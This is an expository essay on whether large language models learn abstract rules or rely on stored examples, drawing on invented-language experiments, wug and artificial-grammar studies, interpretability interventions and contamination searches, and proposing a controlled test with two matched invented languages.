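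Nobody has put large language models through exactly this course, but their training text contains natural versions of it. Board game rules, contracts, textbooks and software manuals all define new terms and then use them. Lake and Baroni's experiment makes it plausible that a model could learn from such text how to handle a new vocabulary. It also supports the sceptics' point about practice with similar exercises, because that practice produced the network's ability, although the network could not have stored the answer to *zup fep*.

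### When a list of tasks is long enough

A model trained on less variety than a hundred thousand languages might simply memorise its tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Allan Raventós and colleagues looked for the amount of variety at which this stops, using arithmetic instead of language. Each task is roughly like working out the prices of eight goods from a few shopping baskets and their slightly inaccurate totals. The prices stay the same within a prompt but differ between tasks.

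Because the task is so simple, experimenters can calculate what different learners would do. Suppose the shops sell only apples, and a learner has trained on two shops that charge 1 and 2 per apple. A new shop charges 4 for one apple and 8 for two. A learner that only chooses among the shops it knows will pick the price of 2, which is the closest, and predict 6 for three apples.

A more general method, ridge regression, estimates the price directly as

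price = Σ(quantity × total) / (Σ quantity² + *σ*²),

where *σ*² measures how inaccurate the totals are and pulls the estimate slightly towards zero. With *σ*² at 0.25, this gives 20 / 5.25, or about 3.8, and predicts 11.4 for three apples. The right answer is 12.

Raventós and colleagues trained small models on different numbers of regression tasks. With few tasks, the models behaved like a learner that can only choose from the tasks it was trained on, and they did badly on new ones. At roughly 16,000 to 33,000 tasks, they began to behave like ridge regression, and with still more tasks they solved new problems about as well as ridge regression does. A learner that could only choose from the same long list of training tasks would have done worse on the new problems, so the models were doing more than looking for the closest match.

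This is the clearest evidence against treating all in-context learning as a choice among tasks from training, as the simplest Bayesian account does. The experiment by Xie and colleagues used five "concepts", which would be far below any such threshold, and this may be why their models failed on new ones. But the new tasks in the shop experiment differed from the training tasks only in their prices. No shop had a different kind of bill, such as one with a discount for large orders, so the experiment doesn't show that the models could have handled one.

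The threshold can't be applied to large models because it depends on the kind of task, and nobody knows how to count the tasks in web text. That text is varied, so large models may well be above the threshold for common kinds of rule, such as noun endings, and below it for rare ones. This would fit the uneven results with invented grammars better than a general claim that models can or can't learn new tasks.

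### Impossible languages

When researchers know the training text, they can also separate a language's rarity from its difficulty, which tests with odd programming languages could not do. If two models start with random weights and learn from equal amounts of text in different languages, neither language starts out more familiar, so any difference in how well the models learn must come from the languages and the design of the network.

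Noam Chomsky got linguists interested in such comparisons. In 2023, he and two co-authors argued that linguists can learn nothing from language models, because the models can learn "impossible" languages, with rules that no human language has, as easily as real ones. As evidence, they cited a 2020 experiment by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, described in Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* Mitchell and Bowers altered English in three bizarre ways, for example by cutting each sentence at a random point and reversing the second part. Their networks, of an older type than today's language models, learned the altered versions almost as well as English.

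Julie Kallini and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) with small models similar to GPT-2. They made a dozen impossible languages from English. One reversed every sentence, and another swapped the second and third words in each group of three. The subtlest, "word hop", removed the verb ending that distinguishes "runs" from "run" and put a special marker four words after the verb instead.

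The model trained on ordinary English learned faster and made better final predictions than nearly all the others. The word hop model predicted almost as well on average, because most words in its training text are unchanged, but it had more trouble with the displaced markers than the English model had with ordinary verb endings. Kallini and colleagues attribute some of the differences to "information locality", the tendency of words that help predict each other to stand close together. Ordinary English has more of it than most of the altered versions.

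Tim Hunter, a linguist at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that word hop was not a fair test of Chomsky's claim because it differs from English in two ways. English puts the ending on the verb itself, while word hop puts the marker further away and sets its position by counting words. Real languages often place related elements at a distance, but they do so according to phrases rather than by counting. Hunter proposed comparing word hop with a language that also moves the marker but sets its position by the structure of the sentence. If that language were harder for models than word hop, their biases would not match those of people.

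Two later studies tested more languages and reached different conclusions. In *Anything Goes?* (2025), Xiulin Yang and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on 12 languages and altered versions of them. The models could mostly distinguish a real language from its own impossible versions, but they learned some impossible languages more easily than some real ones. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), Imry Ziv and colleagues found that GPT-2 usually learned a language and its impossible counterpart equally easily. The preference Kallini and colleagues found in English is therefore weaker than it first seemed, and may depend on the language and on how experimenters alter it.

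The inventor of a test language might choose a rule that depends on counting words to rule out help from known languages, but a low score could then reflect the network's bias toward nearby clues. It is uncertain how far this applies to the newest models. A reasoning model can write out a sentence, number the words and put a marker after the fourth one, which the small GPT-2 models had no way to do. GPT-5's success with object-verb-subject order also suggests that explicit rules can overcome word-order biases, although a few human languages do use that order. A simple test would be to give a reasoning model the rules of word hop and of Hunter's proposed language, with the same invented words in both.

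## Can a rule be told apart from stored examples?

Knowing a model's training text can help explain where an ability came from, but not whether the model learned a rule or stored examples. A model that turns *tibo* into *tibone* may have a rule that adds *-ne* to any noun. It may instead work like an exemplar model, which stores individual examples and treats a new word like the stored words it most resembles. Psychologists debated the same two possibilities in people for decades before anyone tested a language model.

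### Wugs and letter pairs

In 1958, Jean Berko showed children a picture of an imaginary creature called a wug, then a picture of two, and asked them to name the pair. Most answered "wugs". *Wug* is a nonce word, made up to test how learners treat a word they have never met, so the children could not have memorised its plural. But *wug* rhymes with *bug*, so a child who imitated *bugs* would have given the same answer.

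In a 1967 study that avoided familiar words, Arthur Reber had adults memorise strings of letters that looked random but came from an artificial grammar, a set of rules for which letter may follow which. He then told them that there were rules and had them sort new strings into correct and incorrect ones. They did better than chance but could say little about how they did it. Reber concluded that they had learned the grammar without noticing.

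Memory for pairs of letters could produce much the same result. Suppose *XXVJ* is correct and *XXTJ* is not. Somebody who remembers seeing *XV* often and *XT* never can reject the second string without knowing any grammar. In 1990, Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau found that people who had studied only the letter pairs judged whole strings nearly as well as people who had studied whole strings.

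Changing the letters makes remembered letter pairs useless. Reber found in 1969 that practice with one set of letters still helped people memorise strings from the same grammar in another set. Lee Brooks and John Vokey argued in 1991 that this transfer did not require a rule. Somebody who remembers *XVVVJ* might accept *BCCCD* because both have a triple letter in the middle. That comparison is abstract, since the two strings share no letters, but it relies on one remembered example.

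### Infants and new syllables

In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues ran the best-known test with new symbols. They played seven-month-old infants two minutes of made-up syllables in either an ABA pattern, such as *ga ti ga*, or an ABB pattern, such as *ga ti ti*. They then played new syllables in both patterns, such as *wo fe wo* and *wo fe fe*. In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants listened longer to the pattern they had not heard before.

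Two further experiments ruled out simpler cues. In the second experiment, Marcus and colleagues changed the syllables so that the infants could not rely on a pattern of voiced and unvoiced consonants. An infant could also tell ABB from ABA by noticing only whether a syllable was repeated immediately, so the third experiment compared AAB with ABB, which both contain an immediate repetition. The infants still distinguished the patterns in both experiments.

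*A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019) explains that Marcus and colleagues argued that counting could not produce this result, because an infant who had never heard *wo* or *fe* had no counts for them. They proposed that infants store the syllables in variables and learn a relation between the variables, such as "the first equals the third". A small neural network that Marcus and colleagues trained on the same syllables failed the test.

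Other researchers soon built networks that did better. One, by Michiro Negishi, represented each syllable with numbers for features such as vowel height, and it made larger errors on syllables in the wrong pattern. Marcus replied that a unit that can hold any number is already a kind of variable. Alhama and Zuidema were not convinced, and judged that what a network needs to generalise was still an open question after twenty years.

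The infants' success is now in doubt too. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test of ABA against ABB in 30 laboratories, using new syllables suited to infants from many language backgrounds. It analysed 650 infants aged 5 to 12 months and found strong evidence of no effect. Only one of the 31 samples showed any sign of rule learning. An earlier analysis of 91 studies had found an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 to 1.19 in the original experiments.

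Listening times are an indirect measure, so the new result doesn't prove that infants can't learn such rules. But the 1999 study is no longer firm evidence that they do. New symbols remain the most useful control in this literature, because they stop a learner from succeeding by remembering pairs.

### Three human experiments repeated on chatbots

*Implicit In-Context Learning* (Ma and Xu, 2025) gave GPT-4o and o3-mini three artificial-language tests that psychologists had designed for people. The first, by Kathryn Schuler and colleagues, taught nine nouns. Some took the regular plural ending *-ka*, and each of the others had its own ending. Learners then had to form the plurals of six new nouns.

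Schuler and colleagues chose the numbers to test the linguist Charles Yang's tolerance principle, which predicts that children will adopt a rule for *N* words only if it has at most

*N* / ln *N*

exceptions. For nine words the limit is about 4.1, so children should accept a rule with four exceptions and reject one with six.

| Share of new nouns given *-ka* | Five regular, four exceptions | Three regular, six exceptions |
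|---|---|---|
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| Adults | 65% | 51.7% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |
| Share of *-ka* among the plurals shown | 75.5% | 59.2% |

The children's answers fit the principle. The adults and o3-mini used *-ka* about as often as it had appeared in the plurals they had seen, because the regular nouns were also the most frequent. Ma and Xu interpret this as probability matching, which one would expect of a learner that draws on stored examples.

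The individual results suggest otherwise, because some adults used *-ka* every time and others seldom or never did. o3-mini's runs divided in a similar way. If half the runs adopt a rule and half don't, the average is 50% even though no single run matches any probability. GPT-4o's low scores are also less certain than they look, because its 15 runs used only three orderings of the text, at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly the same each time.

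In the second experiment, sentences had two kinds of phrase, and each kind began with its own marker word. For instance, if *alt deech erd hift* is correct, *alt hift erd deech* is wrong because the markers go with the wrong words. After reading 24 correct sentences, o3-mini rejected nearly every new sentence, right or wrong. In many runs, it explained that a correct sentence had to match one of the examples, and its answers fit that explanation well. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the correct sentences and none of the wrong ones.

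The third experiment used letter strings like Reber's and gave the models feedback on whether each answer was right. Both models improved with practice and found the simpler of two grammars easier, as people do. Each incorrect string differed from a correct one by a single letter, as *XXTJ* does from *XXVJ*, so memory for letter pairs may explain much of the improvement. The experiment did not switch to new letters at the end, which would have tested this explanation. Both models are now old, and o3-mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting.

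### *Pepulativity* or *pepulativeness*

Regular plurals are a poor test because a rule and stored examples predict the same answers. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) instead studies the endings *-ity* and *-ness*, which turn adjectives into nouns, because the predictions differ there. Adjectives in *-able* nearly always take *-ity*, and those in *-ish* take *-ness*. Adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* vary, as in *sensitivity* but *manipulativeness*.

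The researchers made up 200 adjectives, 50 with each of these four endings, and checked that none occurred in the training text of GPT-J, an open model from 2021. For each one, they measured whether GPT-J gave a higher probability to the noun in *-ity* or the noun in *-ness*. They then trained two simple programs on adjectives from the same text. One program extracts rules and applies the most reliable rule that fits the new word. The other is an exemplar model, which calculates

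score(*-ness*) = Σ similarity(new word, stored word) × frequency of the stored noun

over all stored adjectives that take *-ness*, does the same for *-ity*, and picks the higher score. The researchers also ran both programs in a version that counted each word only once, however often it occurred.

The two accounts predict different nouns for the made-up adjective *pepulative*. The rule program selected *pepulativity*, because its most reliable rule attaches *-ity* to adjectives in *-tive*. Even among nouns formed from adjectives in *-lative*, 88 end in *-ity* and only 27 in *-ness*. But *pepulative* closely resembles *manipulative*, and *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times in the training text, against 26 for *manipulativity*. The exemplar model that counted every occurrence therefore selected *pepulativeness*, as did GPT-J.

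Over all the adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous*, this exemplar model agreed with GPT-J about 69% and 70% of the time, respectively. The better version of the rule program agreed 66% of the time on each. The difference favours stored examples, but it is small and, for *-ive*, not statistically reliable. Guessing would give about 50%, so neither program predicts GPT-J very well.

Hofmann and colleagues' second argument concerns real words. They reason that if a model builds *selfishness* by rule, the word's frequency in training should not matter. But GPT-J was more confident about frequent nouns than rare ones, even with completely regular endings such as *-ish*. The researchers conclude that GPT-J uses no rules for these nouns.

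A learner can store a common word and still have a rule for new ones, so that conclusion is too strong. Psychologists have found that people retrieve frequent regular forms as wholes, but few would conclude that people can't apply the rule to a word they have never heard. A frequency effect for *selfishness* is evidence that GPT-J has stored that word, but much weaker evidence about how it handles the made-up *friquish*.

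Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 English speakers to choose between the nouns. The exemplar model that counted each word once matched their choices best. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on only 44% of the adjectives in *-ive* and 40% of those in *-ous*. Neuroscience News' *AI LLMs Learn Like Us, But Without Abstract Thought*, a university press release about the study, quotes its senior author, Janet Pierrehumbert, as saying that language models "do not think as abstractly as humans do". The headline overstates the results, because people seemed to rely on analogy as well. However, they generalised from the variety of words they knew, while GPT-J's choices were influenced by how often each word occurred.

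All of this concerns habits that GPT-J learned from English during training. A rule given in a prompt is harder for the exemplar account to explain. Marmonier and colleagues wrote explanations that helped GPT-4o mini form enciphered plurals, even though the prompt already contained the examples. An exemplar model can't use an explanation, so the examples can't account for the improvement.

### Which comes first, the class or the word?

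Researchers can also look for abstraction by tracking what a model learns during training. If it learns what whole classes of words have in common before it learns about individual words, it probably did not build the classes from stored examples. Jian and Manning (2026) report this order in GPT-2 small in *Humans and transformer LMs*.

The researchers examined how the model continued phrases such as "gave away free burritos to the" and "goes to the". Verbs like *give* and *sell* call for a recipient, and verbs like *go* and *walk* call for a place. At many points in training, they compared the model's next-word probabilities after each verb. Differences between the two classes appeared about 50 training steps before differences within a class. With another pair of classes, verbs like *speak* and verbs like *spray*, both kinds of difference appeared at the same time.

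As a control, Jian and Manning built a learner that only counted which words occurred near each verb. This learner showed individual differences first, the opposite order to GPT-2. They concluded that GPT-2 has a bias towards abstraction.

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, showed that a learner with no classes at all can produce GPT-2's order. Their learner keeps a separate record for each verb, and nothing it learns about *give* affects *sell*. At first it considers every next word equally likely. Its estimate for each verb then moves smoothly towards that verb's true probabilities:

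estimate = (1 − *α*) × equal probabilities + *α* × true probabilities,

where *α* grows from 0 to 1 during training.

Suppose, for example, that only four words can come next: *family*, *public*, *airport* and *scene*. Their true probabilities are 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% after *give*, 30%, 50%, 10% and 10% after *sell*, and 10%, 10%, 50% and 30% after *go*. The table gives the distance between the learner's estimates on the scale both studies used, which runs from 0 for identical predictions to 0.69 for completely different ones.

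| Progress (*α*) | *give* and *sell* (same class) | *give* and *go* (different classes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.0020 |
| 0.5 | 0.0077 | 0.048 |
| 0.6 | 0.0106 | 0.070 |

The learner passes the test for classes once verbs from different classes are further apart than verbs from the same class. This is already true at 0.1, when both distances are tiny. The learner passes the test for individual verbs once the distance within a class exceeds a fixed threshold of 0.01, which happens only between 0.5 and 0.6. Although the learner has never compared two verbs, the classes seem to come first because the test for classes is relative and the test for individual verbs is absolute.

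Real learners see one word at a time, and the first few may be unrepresentative. To include this, Houghton and Kapatsinski used a second learner, which estimates the probability of each next word as

(count + *k*) / (*n* + *kV*),

where *n* is the number of words seen after the verb, *V* is the size of the vocabulary, here 1,000, and *k* controls how cautious the learner is. With *k* at 0.001, a single observation raises a word's probability from 0.1% to 50%. Each verb immediately looks unique, and individual differences came first in 99% of the simulations. With *k* at 1, the same observation raises the probability only to 0.2%, and classes came first in 70%.

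Jian and Manning's control was a learner of this type with only one value of *k*, so it couldn't show that the order depends on caution. The reply removes the order of learning as evidence for either side, but it doesn't prove that GPT-2 memorises. Houghton and Kapatsinski also doubt that a network keeps the two kinds of knowledge separate, because what a learner knows about *give* includes what *give* shares with *sell*.

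### Maps of a model's activity

Because a model's behaviour can fit both accounts, some researchers look inside the model instead. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, gave Llama 3.1 long sequences of familiar words such as *apple* and *bird*. They placed the words on a grid that the model was not shown, and produced each sequence by stepping at random from one word to a neighbour. The words' positions on the grid were unrelated to their ordinary meanings. As the sequence got longer, the model's internal representations of the words shifted until those of neighbouring words were close together.

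The prompt had therefore changed how the model represented familiar words. This matters for invented languages, where a word may have to take on a new role. But the map alone doesn't show that the model had learned a rule. Neighbours on the grid also occur next to each other in the text, so a model that only blended each word with the words around it could produce a similar map.

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used a task in which rule learning and word-by-word learning lead to different behaviour. A player sees one of four nonce words, such as *baf* or *zir*, and answers "left" or "right" for a reward. Then all the correct answers switch without warning. A player who has grasped that there are two sets of answers can change them all after one mistake, while a player who has learned each word separately must make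 a mistake on every word.

People did this much more often than the models. In the sessions where the models succeeded, their accuracy jumped to about 80% right after the first mistake, compared with over 90% for people. Some jump was inevitable because the researchers had selected these sessions for high accuracy at that point, but they present the jump as a striking similarity between models and people.

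The internal measurements are more informative. Zeng and Wang trained a simple program on a model's activity for two of the words to identify which set of answers was in force, then tested it on the other two words. It was right 85% of the time in successful sessions and 75% in the others. So the model's representation of the current set of answers depended less on the particular word in successful sessions than in the others.

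This is still a correlation, because information can be present in a model's activity without affecting its answers. Zeng and Wang therefore trained models to make this internal pattern more regular, without training them on the task's text. The share of successful sessions rose from 16.2% to 43.2%, compared with 76.1% after ordinary training on examples of the task.

The first of these results is better evidence than the correlation, but it doesn't show that the pattern is the cause. The training procedure sorted the models' activity by which set of answers was correct at the time, information the models normally have to infer. It may have taught them to track switches between the sets, with the regular pattern as a side effect.

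### Moving a role from one prompt to another

A more precise intervention changes a small part of the model's internal activity while it works on a single prompt, without changing the weights. If the answer then changes as a theory predicts, the model was using that part. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Marcus's patterns in Llama3-70B.

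The model saw two complete examples of a pattern and had to finish a third. Given *ga ti ga*, *wo fe wo* and *li na*, for instance, it should answer *li*. The researchers drew the words at random, so no association between them could help. The model was right 95% of the time. Yang and colleagues propose that it solves the task in three stages, each carried out by a different group of attention heads.

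1. Early heads compare the words within each example. At the second *ga*, they find the matching first *ga* and mark the word's role as "same as the first".
2. Middle heads look back from the end of the prompt to the last word of each earlier example, and predict that the missing word will have the same role.
3. Late heads find the word that has this role in the unfinished example, which is *li*.

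To test this, the researchers used pairs of prompts in which the answer was the same word but its role was different.

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | *ga ti ga*, *wo fe wo* | *ti ga ga*, *fe wo wo* |
| To complete | *li na* | *na li* |
| Correct answer | *li* | *li* |
| Role of the answer | Same as the first word | Same as the second word |

The researchers copied the activity of selected heads from the second prompt into the first. The model should still answer *li* if those heads carried the word itself, but its prediction should shift towards *na*, the second word of *li na*, if they carried the role. Copying the activity of the early and middle heads produced this shift, as expected if they carried the role. A separate test with swapped words showed that the late heads carried the word.

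Copying activity shows that these heads can change the answer, but not that the model depends on them. The researchers therefore switched off the most important heads in each group, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off other heads in the same layers, they needed to switch off nearly all of them to cause the same drop.

This is the best available evidence that a large language model can represent a role separately from the word that fills it. The separation is imperfect because the early and middle heads kept some information about the particular words. The experiments also covered one model and two very simple patterns, and the interventions used only about 20 prompts at a time.

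In the second stage, the model uses the earlier examples, as an exemplar model would, but it compares them by role and ignores most of what is specific to the words. This mechanism also doesn't fit neatly on either side of the old dispute between rules and stored examples. It is close to what Brooks and Vokey suggested people do with *XVVVJ* and *BCCCD*.

### A perfect score without the rule

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch on the same two patterns to find out when such roles develop. They replaced the average activity for one role with that for the other and measured the flip rate, which is how often the model switched to the answer the other pattern requires.

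In one experiment, the models could use a shortcut. During training, some words appeared only in role A and others only in role B. A model could then complete the unfinished example by picking its word from the same group as the last word of the finished one, without detecting any repetition. When every word was restricted in this way, the models still scored almost perfectly on ordinary test items, but the flip rate fell from 98% without any restrictions to nearly zero.

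Li and Webb then exchanged the two groups of words, so that the shortcut gave wrong answers. Models with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, while models with much larger vocabularies passed, even when every word had been restricted in training. Training on more patterns also helped. With 100 words, the flip rate was 5% after training on two patterns and 95% after training on ten. Some models with small vocabularies developed roles only when training continued long after their scores had stopped improving.

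The results agree with the regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues, in which models needed many different tasks before they generalised to new ones. They also show that two models with the same high score can work in different ways. However, the small models reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues had found. They developed the early heads but applied the pattern to new words by another method.

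### From syllable patterns to a language

None of these four studies of internal activity intervened on a model while it translated an invented language. They used new sequences or made-up words, but no grammar that links sentences to meanings. The nearest case is a 2024 study by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, who gave models strings from random artificial grammars and had them produce more. The researchers found attention heads that track which symbol tends to follow the last few, a more elaborate version of the knowledge of letter pairs that Perruchet and Pacteau found in people.

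Yang and colleagues' method would suit the toy language well. In one prompt, the examples could show that the one who sees comes first, so that *vesha tibo mup* means "The dog sees the bird". In another, they could show the reverse order, so that the same words mean "The bird sees the dog". Researchers could copy the model's activity at the examples from one prompt into the other, then ask the model to translate a sentence whose nouns weren't in the examples. If the translation swapped who sees whom, the model would be using a representation of word order that doesn't depend on the nouns in the examples.

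## What a controlled test would have to include

Marmonier and colleagues separated rules from examples, but their enciphered languages kept the grammar of French and Latin. Levine and colleagues knew roughly what talkie was trained on, but talkie was too weak to learn much from a prompt. Most experiments of this kind address one objection and leave another open. A single experiment could address the main objections if it used two invented languages that differ in one rule and two models that differ in their training data.

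### Two languages with one difference

The toy language, in which "The dog sees the child" is *vesha tibo ralk*, can illustrate the pair. Suppose the ending *-lo* turns a statement into a question, and *sen*, "today", comes first in a sentence. In one version of the language, *-lo* goes on the verb, as question endings do in Korean. In the other, it goes on the third word, whatever that word is.

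| English | Ending on the verb | Ending on the third word |
|---|---|---|
| Does the dog see the child? | *veshalo tibo ralk* | *vesha tibo ralklo* |
| Does the dog see the child today? | *sen veshalo tibo ralk* | *sen vesha tibolo ralk* |

The third-word rule is unattested, meaning nobody has found it in a human language. *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) notes that no known language has a rule that requires counting past the second position. "Unattested" is a safer word than "impossible". *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) points out that linguists have no solid theory of what human grammar rules out, and no good reason to call one unattested rule more impossible than another.

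The two versions use the same words and sentence lengths, but the third-word rule may still be harder to learn. To check, researchers can train small models from random weights on equal amounts of text in each language. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* measured difficulty by the lowest perplexity a model reached and by the area under its perplexity curve during training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

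Learning speed and final accuracy can disagree. Xu and colleagues found that models often learned unusual word orders more slowly but ended up about equally good on some tests, and they note that there is no agreed measure of how learnable a language is. Models should therefore learn both languages in a pair at the same speed and to the same final accuracy, especially in placing *-lo*, because an average over all the words would mostly reflect words that are the same in both languages. Half the pairs should also put the verb last, so that a model's general preference for one word order can't favour either rule.

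If the first pair doesn't match, the researchers can try other unattested rules. They will probably find one that matches, because models learn many impossible languages as easily as real ones, according to the review *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025).

### New words, kept private

A program should generate the test languages after the model's training ends, and the researchers should keep them private, because leaked questions can raise scores substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training a small Qwen model on data that included the questions from six tests raised its average score on them from 42.5% to 53.3%.

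Even running a test can leak its contents. Zimmerman and colleagues tried out the rules of their invented languages on ChatGPT before their main experiment, and weeks later the model seemed to have retained fragments of one rule. They think the rules are very unlikely to have reached the models they later tested, but they can't exclude the possibility. Researchers should run models on their own computers where they can, and generate a new set of languages for each commercial model.

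### Searching the training text for a rule

New words don't guarantee a new rule, so the researchers also need to search the training text. This requires a model with public training text, such as OLMo. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) describe a fast search tool in *Infini-gram*. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in a text in alphabetical order of the words that start there. For the text "the dog sees the child", the list is:

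1. child
2. dog sees the child
3. sees the child
4. the child
5. the dog sees the child

Both occurrences of "the" are now next to each other. To count a phrase, the program finds the first and last entries that begin with it by repeatedly halving the list. It can count a phrase in 1.4 trillion tokens in under 20 milliseconds on average, without reading the whole text.

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of index to trace a model's answer. It finds stretches of the answer that occur word for word in 4.6 trillion tokens of OLMo 2's training text, keeps the longest and most unusual, and shows up to ten documents for each. Its developers warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer.

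OLMoTrace also merges overlapping matches when it displays them. If one document contained *vesha tibo* and another contained *tibo ralk*, it would highlight all of *vesha tibo ralk*, even if no document contained the whole sentence. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) notes this problem and describes a similar tool that also looks up the whole answer. To check held-out combinations, researchers need the unmerged matches.

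The larger problem is that both tools look for strings, and a rule can be worded in many ways. Two grammar books can describe the same question ending without sharing a sentence. Copied code with renamed variables poses a milder version of this problem. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) presents a search that tolerates such changes. It leaves out code that does the same job in a different way, because that code may generalise over many sources and so have no single original, as is usually the case with a grammatical rule.

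In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched text from Olmo 3's training data for passages similar in meaning to test questions. They converted the text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A language model then judged whether the closest matches to each question were equivalent to it. They found equivalents for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set from Codeforces. No standard filter on its own removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

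If a model's training text includes reworded versions of some test questions, its scores can also rise on questions that have no equivalent in that text. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on rewritten versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a reasoning test, and its score on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Training on texts that only resembled the puzzles made little difference. Sceptics are right that overlap can be hard to see, but a loose resemblance may not help a model much.

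To search the training text for the third-word rule, researchers could write descriptions of it in many wordings, add sample sentences with glosses, and read the closest matches. They would still miss some relevant passages. Spiesberger and colleagues were able to search only 1% of the text from the main stages of training, and their judge missed 30% of one type of match. Researchers could test this method by inserting a few hundred descriptions of the rule into a copy of the training text and reporting how many the search finds.

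### Prompts, traps and spellings

The test should give each model four kinds of prompt: a word list alone, the list with examples, the list with rules, and the list with both. This separates the benefit of the rules from that of the examples. Testing several wordings of each prompt would show whether a result depends on phrasing. Zimmerman and colleagues used three wordings for nearly all their rules and ran each rule 50 times on each model.

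The study also tested whether a model was merely repeating what was in its prompt. Two prompts listed the same letter pairs, all rare in English. The first asked for an ordinary English story, while the second presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. In GPT-4o's typical story, the rare pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs after the first prompt and 57% after the second. Llama, the only base model in the study, showed no reliable difference between the two prompts.

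Some test sentences should use combinations held out of the prompt. If no question in the prompt contains *sen*, a learner that copies the closest example, *vesha tibo ralklo*, will write *sen vesha tibo ralklo*, whereas the third-word rule gives *sen vesha tibolo ralk*. In the other language, copying *veshalo* gives the right answer, so that language needs a different trap that is equally likely to mislead. An irregular form could provide one, as *tibu* did for plurals. If the prompt gives *dormu* as the question form of *dorm*, a learner that relies on resemblance might turn the regular verb *dorn* into *dornu* instead of *dornlo*.

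Both languages should also appear in about five scrambled spellings, to control for tokenisation. Zimmerman and colleagues ran sample answers through 13 tokenisers. The answers to their hardest task were mostly digits and punctuation, and they also broke into the most tokens for their length, so the effects of the rule and the spelling are hard to separate. Suppose a model scores 90% and 70% on the two languages in one spelling and 75% and 55% in another. The second spelling lowers both scores by 15 points, but the difference between the languages is still 20, so tokenisation doesn't explain it. If the difference varied a lot between spellings, tokenisation would probably be part of the cause.

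### Rivals that have no rule

Three simpler learners should take the same test: an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from the words just before it, a program that copies the nearest example, and an exemplar model. Infini-gram can serve as the first. It finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in its text and estimates

*P*(next token) = count(ending + next token) / count(ending).

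An n-gram model with no fixed length limit, which predicts the next token by counting matching sequences in existing text, is a serious baseline. In ordinary human writing, it gave the correct next token a probability above one half 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a version limited to five tokens. When Zimmerman and colleagues used it to predict the start of the right answer to 12 prompts from their study that asked for a translation, it succeeded with only one. But its counts came from existing training text, which contained few of the invented forms, so a fair baseline should also be able to search the prompt.

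The comparison is useful only on questions where the rivals and the rule give different answers, as they did for many of the made-up adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* that Hofmann and colleagues used. Researchers should also test the rivals against the language model's pass mark before looking at the language model's results, because the rivals may pass too. In Houghton and Kapatsinski's simulations, the smoothest learner stored every verb separately and still passed a published test for abstraction 85% of the time.

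### People, tools and written reasoning

Several people should learn each language from the same materials. The student who took the Camlang test spent about 11 minutes on each question, and at that pace 390 questions would take one person more than 70 hours. Twenty people could answer about 20 questions each. Each person should learn only one of the two languages, because practice with one would help with the other. Their scores would show whether the materials are good enough to learn from and whether people also find the third-word rule harder. The researchers should record which languages each person already knows, since people, like models, have prior exposure to languages.

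The researchers also need a policy on written reasoning and code, because counting to the third word is much easier for a model that can number the words in writing or run a program. Both are legitimate ways to follow a rule, but they test different abilities, so each model should take the test without written reasoning, with it, and with both written reasoning and code. The researchers should choose in advance which condition will provide the main result. For a comparison with a base model, that would have to be the condition without written reasoning.

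The researchers should register their predictions, scoring and sample sizes before the test. At the same time, they can publish a digital fingerprint of the secret test files, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. They can use it later to prove that they used the original questions.

### Separating exposure from difficulty

The central comparison needs two models with the same design and amount of training. One is trained on ordinary web text. The other is trained on the same text, but with other text of similar quality replacing anything in or about languages that mark questions with a verb ending, and any grammar exercises involving such endings. English text can stay because English has no such ending. The scores below are invented for illustration.

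| Illustrative score | Ending on the verb | Ending on the third word | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-trained model | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Twin without related text | 60 | 50 | 10 |

The twin has read about neither rule, so its loss of 10 points must come from the third-word rule being harder. This is the difficulty that the earlier matching failed to remove. The web-trained model loses 20 points, so

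effect of exposure = (90 − 70) − (60 − 50) = 10.

Exposure to the common rule therefore accounts for 10 of the 20 points lost.

This calculation assumes that the harder rule lowers both models' scores by the same number of points. Points may be the wrong scale, since a model has less room to improve near 100%. The web-trained model's odds of answering correctly fall from 9:1 to 7:3, a factor of 3.9, while the twin's fall by a factor of 1.5. On the odds scale, exposure accounts for about 70% of the loss. The researchers should therefore choose the scale in advance.

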